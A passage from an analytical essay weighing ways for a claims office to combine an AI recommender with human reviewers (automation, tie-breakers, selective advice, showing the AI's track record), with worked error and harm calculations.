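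Automating the case types where the AI is strong leaves its rare errors uncorrected. For layoffs, all 30 of its mistakes would stand. In the earlier example, reviewers corrected 20 of them but also overturned 40 correct recommendations, so automation is better for layoffs unless a missed error is more than twice as harmful as a wrong override. Showing reviewers the record might preserve some of those corrections, but regular blind re-review of the automated claims is a more reliable safeguard.

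The risk of reviewers losing skill is a fairly weak argument for displaying the track record. Berger and colleagues warn that people who always receive AI advice may lose the ability to judge cases themselves, and Noti and Chen found an early sign of this. Participants without advice predicted a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their average. The algorithm never predicted zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost never did. Those who saw the estimates only in selected cases predicted zero 11% of the time. Fifty predictions can't show what happens over years of work, but this result favours having reviewers judge some claims without the AI. A track record shown after the recommendation doesn't give them that practice, and neither does automation, at least for the case types it takes away.

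### When each approach is the better choice

Automation suits a case type when the AI alone is clearly more accurate than reviewers who have its help, the law permits automatic decisions, and mistakes are easy to reverse. A tie-breaker makes sense when reviewers judge claims well without the AI, don't share too many of its errors, and have senior colleagues with time for a quarter or more of the claims. Selective advice needs a large stock of past claims that people judged before seeing the AI's answer, and enough new claims to retrain the selection as the AI and the staff change.

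Showing reviewers the record is the better choice when a person must decide every claim, that person often knows things the AI doesn't, and a trial has shown that seeing the record improves their overrides. It is also easier to undo than a new division of labour if it fails. An office that has the AI's record but hasn't measured its reviewers' accuracy is ready only to run a trial.

The choice can differ between payments and refusals. In the earlier example, the AI recommends paying 660 claims and is right on 630, and recommends refusing 340 and is right on 270. Suppose the office pays the 660 automatically and has reviewers decide the other 340 without the AI. At 80% accuracy, they would wrongly refuse 14 workers and wrongly pay 54. The office would make 902 right decisions, hardly more than the AI's 900. But if each wrongful payment counts as 1 unit of harm and each wrongful refusal as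 3, the total harm falls from 240 to 126.

Reviewers who receive only these claims would soon realise that the AI had recommended refusing all of them, and might become more inclined to refuse them too. The office could prevent this by mixing in a random sample of the claims it has paid automatically, which it needs to re-check anyway.
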